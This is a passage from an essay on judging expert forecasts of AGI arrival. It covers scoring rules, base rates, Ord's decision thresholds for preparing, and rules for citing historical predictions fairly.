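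However often he is right, the guard is as uninformative as the experts in the top row of the earlier table, because he gives the same answer whether or not there are robbers. Most technologies people discuss will not arrive in the next five years, so an expert can build a good record by always predicting that they won't. Agreement among such experts can also make a listener too confident. A listener who is 99.9 per cent sure may become 99.999 per cent sure after hearing several of them agree, even though they are all relying on the rule the listener started with.

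Mowshowitz objects that one of Alexander's characters, a futurist who denies that anything will ever change, would not have a superb record if somebody kept score properly. He is right, though how badly the futurist does depends on the scoring rule. Suppose people predict 100 upheavals and five of them happen. One common rule penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever occurred. A futurist who gives every upheaval a 0.1 per cent chance gets a total penalty of about 35, nearly all of it from the five that happened. A forecaster who also gives every upheaval the same chance, but sets it at 5 per cent, gets about 20. Mowshowitz writes that the futurist's Brier score would "explode", but that score only squares the errors, so the two totals would differ little, at 4.99 and 4.75.

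Mowshowitz also points out that a sceptic's success rate depends on the choice of category. Someone who rejects every perpetual-motion machine will always be right, while a columnist who condemns every idea that sounds ridiculous, including untested drugs, may be right less than 90 per cent of the time. A sceptic who dismisses AGI by citing technologies that never arrived therefore has to explain why AGI belongs among them. Mowshowitz still sees some use in automatic scepticism. He imagines the best superforecaster keeping a rock on the desk to represent it, as a reminder not to get overexcited.

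### When a modest chance is enough

Ord's argument doesn't require technologies to arrive earlier than expected often. He wrote in *The Precipice* only that the experts' record is not good enough to bet our lives on. In his essay for Forethought, he imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The experts also think it credible that the volcano will stay quiet, but that doesn't justify the mayor in acting as if it will.

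Whether a small chance of AGI is worth acting on depends on how much preparing costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose preparing for AGI within five years costs 1 unit and would prevent 50 units of harm if AGI arrived by then. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 50, or 2 per cent. A listener who puts the chance at 7.6 per cent should prepare and one who puts it at 1.2 per cent should not, so the decision depends on which row of the earlier table is right. If preparing would prevent 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent and both should prepare. Ord considers advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival, so for him the sensitivity of experts makes little difference to the decision.

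If the harm is large enough, however, the same reasoning would justify preparing for almost anything that nobody can rule out. Preparing still requires a reason to think the chance is more than tiny. What AI can already do is a much better reason than the story about Newcomb, which is true but weak evidence.

The case for preparing for AGI does not depend on an early arrival date. Yudkowsky borrows an example from Russell in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years, which nobody would call too distant to think about today.

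Ord also considers the harm in assuming an early date. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of three to a hundred years, and he puts the chance within five years at about one in five. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so by his estimate a new one keeps about four-fifths of the value it would otherwise have. People who prepared only for an early arrival would give up work like this. They might also lose credibility if the AI did not arrive by a year they had named. Ord thinks that the world at large prepares too little for early AGI, while those who already work on its risks may be planning too much around it.

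### The same standard for both sides

People cite past dismissals of technologies to argue against long AGI timelines, and past overpromises to argue against short ones. The calculation with 2,000 technologies also applies to overpromises, because a critic can find five good examples whether overpromises make up 1 per cent or 20 per cent of the total.

Selected examples also can't supply the rates that Bayes' rule needs. Suppose a listener gives a technology a 10 per cent chance of being near, then hears an expert decline to call it "decades away". If experts do this for 30 per cent of near technologies and only 5 per cent of distant ones, the listener's estimate rises to 40 per cent. If they do it for 30 per cent of distant ones too, the estimate stays at 10. Fusion proves that capable people can keep saying "soon" for decades, but it can't establish whether the rate for distant technologies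 is 5 or 30 per cent. Anyone who rejects Wright as proof that pessimists are insensitive should also reject Bhabha as proof that optimists are.

People also answer fears about AI by citing past fears that they believe were unfounded. The blog post *The doomers were right* (2025) describes people who recall warnings that television would destroy reading and that coffee shops would destroy the social order, and notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI with fears about coffee. These warnings are forecasts of harm rather than of when a technology will arrive, but people select them in the same way. They also don't always check whether the warnings came true. One of the post's examples, the warning that machines would put textile workers out of work, came true for a great many hand weavers.

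Critics can also be selective in their doubts. A commenter on Aird's post complained that there are "too many degrees of freedom" for finding a reason not to count a failed prediction. For example, Fermi communicated his badly, Wright made his in private, and Rutherford's may have provoked the discovery that refuted it. The commenter doubted that these flaws were worse than those of the average twentieth-century expert prediction. This is a fair complaint against anyone who examines only one side's quotations so closely. Equal scrutiny would also excuse many overpromises. The American fusion plan of 1976 depended on money that never came, and Henry Ford gave no date for his flying car.

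### Citing a case fairly

Several rules follow for anyone who wants to use a historical case in an argument about AGI:

1. Decide which claim the case supports. A single case can prove that early surprise is possible. A claim about how often it happens needs a rate from a set of forecasts that somebody scored whole.
2. Go back to the earliest source and keep the qualifications. If the only source is the speaker's own later recollection, as with Wilbur Wright's fifty years, say so.
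3. Compare the statement with the thing the speaker was talking about. Bush doubted a 3,000-mile missile, so the date that counts against him is 1957 and not the Moon landing.
4. Give the speaker's probability if there is one. Fermi's ten per cent is a long way from "impossible".
5. Say who was surprised and what they were in a position to know. A newspaper reader in 1945 and a nuclear physicist in 1938 are evidence for different things.
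6. Tell readers how the case turned up. A case from a list of famous failures deserves less weight than the same case from a list that somebody made without knowing the outcomes.
7. Look for a case in the same field that went the other way, and mention it. Next to Rutherford belong the newspapers that promised cars running on radium, and next to Woolley belongs von Braun's plan to reach Mars in 1982.
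8. Imagine an opponent citing an equally well-documented case for the opposite conclusion. If the natural reply is that one example proves very little, the opponent is entitled to the same reply.
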